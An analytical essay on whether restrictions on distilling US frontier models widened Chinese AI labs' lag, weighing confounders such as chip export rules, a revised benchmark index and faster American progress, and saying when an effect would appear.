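In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind the frontier if the curbs on distillation slowed their development further. It based this on Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind. The nine-month figure is a conditional forecast, and nobody had measured a lag of that length after the restrictions.

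The article also mentions an actual comparison by Epoch AI, which put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic was already citing GLM-5.3 as a distilled model on 12 October, so Z.ai must have collected most of the model's training data before the tightest restrictions. For a newer model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the article gives a score of 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. To convert that score into a lag in months, an analyst would need the date an American model first reached 47 on the same version of the index.

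ChinaTalk's December estimate of six to seven months can't show a recent change either, because it relies on Epoch's average, which goes back to 2023. If the lag had been three months longer than usual for the last two months of a four-year period, the average would have risen by only about four days.

Several other things changed at about the same time, and each could lengthen the measured lag without any effect from distillation.

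- **Rented chips.** The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing capacity to Chinese companies. Reuters reported that reduced access to chips had led Z.ai to delay its releases, which lengthens its lag directly.
- **New chip restrictions.** On 16 November, Washington said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times. This came too late to explain much by December, but its effect could appear in 2027 together with any effect of lost access.
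- **Different hardware.** DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips and has to adapt its software, which may slow it down for a time.
- **A revised index.** Artificial Analysis changed its methodology, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the added benchmarks. The measured gap can therefore widen even if no model has changed. Analysts can correct for this by scoring old and new models on the same version.
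- **Faster American progress.** METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated Anthropic with access to internal data. It found that scores on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as thezvi reports.

Faster American progress could widen the lag to nine months without any change in Chinese laboratories' access to American models. Suppose the whole frontier sped up by a factor of 1.9 in October 2025, while Chinese laboratories stayed at their old speed, seven months behind. In May 2026 they would reach the frontier's October level. From then on, each month of their progress would cover only about half a month of the frontier's, so the lag would grow by almost half a month every month. By December it would be 10.3 months, or 9.3 months if the frontier had sped up by a factor of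 1.5.

The real effect was probably smaller. METR's figure includes models that Anthropic has not released, and thezvi concedes that public models alone fit steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. Chinese laboratories may also have sped up. Still, attributing all growth in the lag since the summer to lost access would overstate the effect of distillation.

### When an effect could appear

A restriction cannot affect a model that its developer has already trained. The delay between collecting data and releasing a model may be short for an upgrade. DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash 1017 on 17 October, about six weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The Information reported that both this model and Kimi K3.1 Pro relied heavily on Astra's outputs, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*. A new model takes longer, because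 its developer has to pretrain it first.

If that report is right, Anthropic's restrictions did not end distillation in October, and some laboratories switched to another teacher model. Suppose a laboratory got half of its frontier data from Claude and then lost 90% of that half. Its total would fall by 45%, or not at all if it replaced the lost data with outputs from Astra. For laboratories that switched, the period after the restriction may begin only with OpenAI's stronger safeguards. A model released in December could still have been trained on data its developer collected in October.

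Stored data would delay the effect further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because developers can keep the useful examples from an expensive query and reuse them. If Alibaba could now collect exchanges at only a tenth of its earlier rate, it would need 30 months to match what it gathered from May to July. The stored data will lose value, however, because Alibaba's campaign targeted Opus 4.6 and 4.7, whose outputs can't teach skills that only newer models have.

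A large effect should therefore appear first in upgrades released from early 2027, and more clearly in newly pretrained models later that year. If distillation is worth the 6.5 months that IFP estimates, and substitutes make up for less than half of that, laboratories that relied on it should eventually lose more than three months relative to the others. The loss should be greatest for the laboratories that relied on it most, and on tasks where the reasoning is hidden and open-weight teachers are weak, which may include advanced cybersecurity. If distillers find a way around the safeguards, these laboratories should start to catch up again.

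If the effect were small, the difference between the two groups would stay below about one month throughout 2027, or the setback would fade within a few months as laboratories switched to other teacher models. If the lag had already begun to grow in mid-2026, faster American progress would better explain at least the early growth. If the laboratories that lost the most rented chips fell behind most, whether or not they had distilled, the chip rules would be the more likely cause.

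Even if the two groups kept pace, distillation might still have been important, because the restrictions may have failed. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. If a laboratory kept pace after losing 5% of its frontier data, we would still know little about how it would do with none. An analyst would need to know how much data distillers still obtain from all American companies combined to tell whether the restrictions failed or distillation had a small effect. Anthropic has published a percentage for its own platform, and OpenAI has published a success rate from internal tests.
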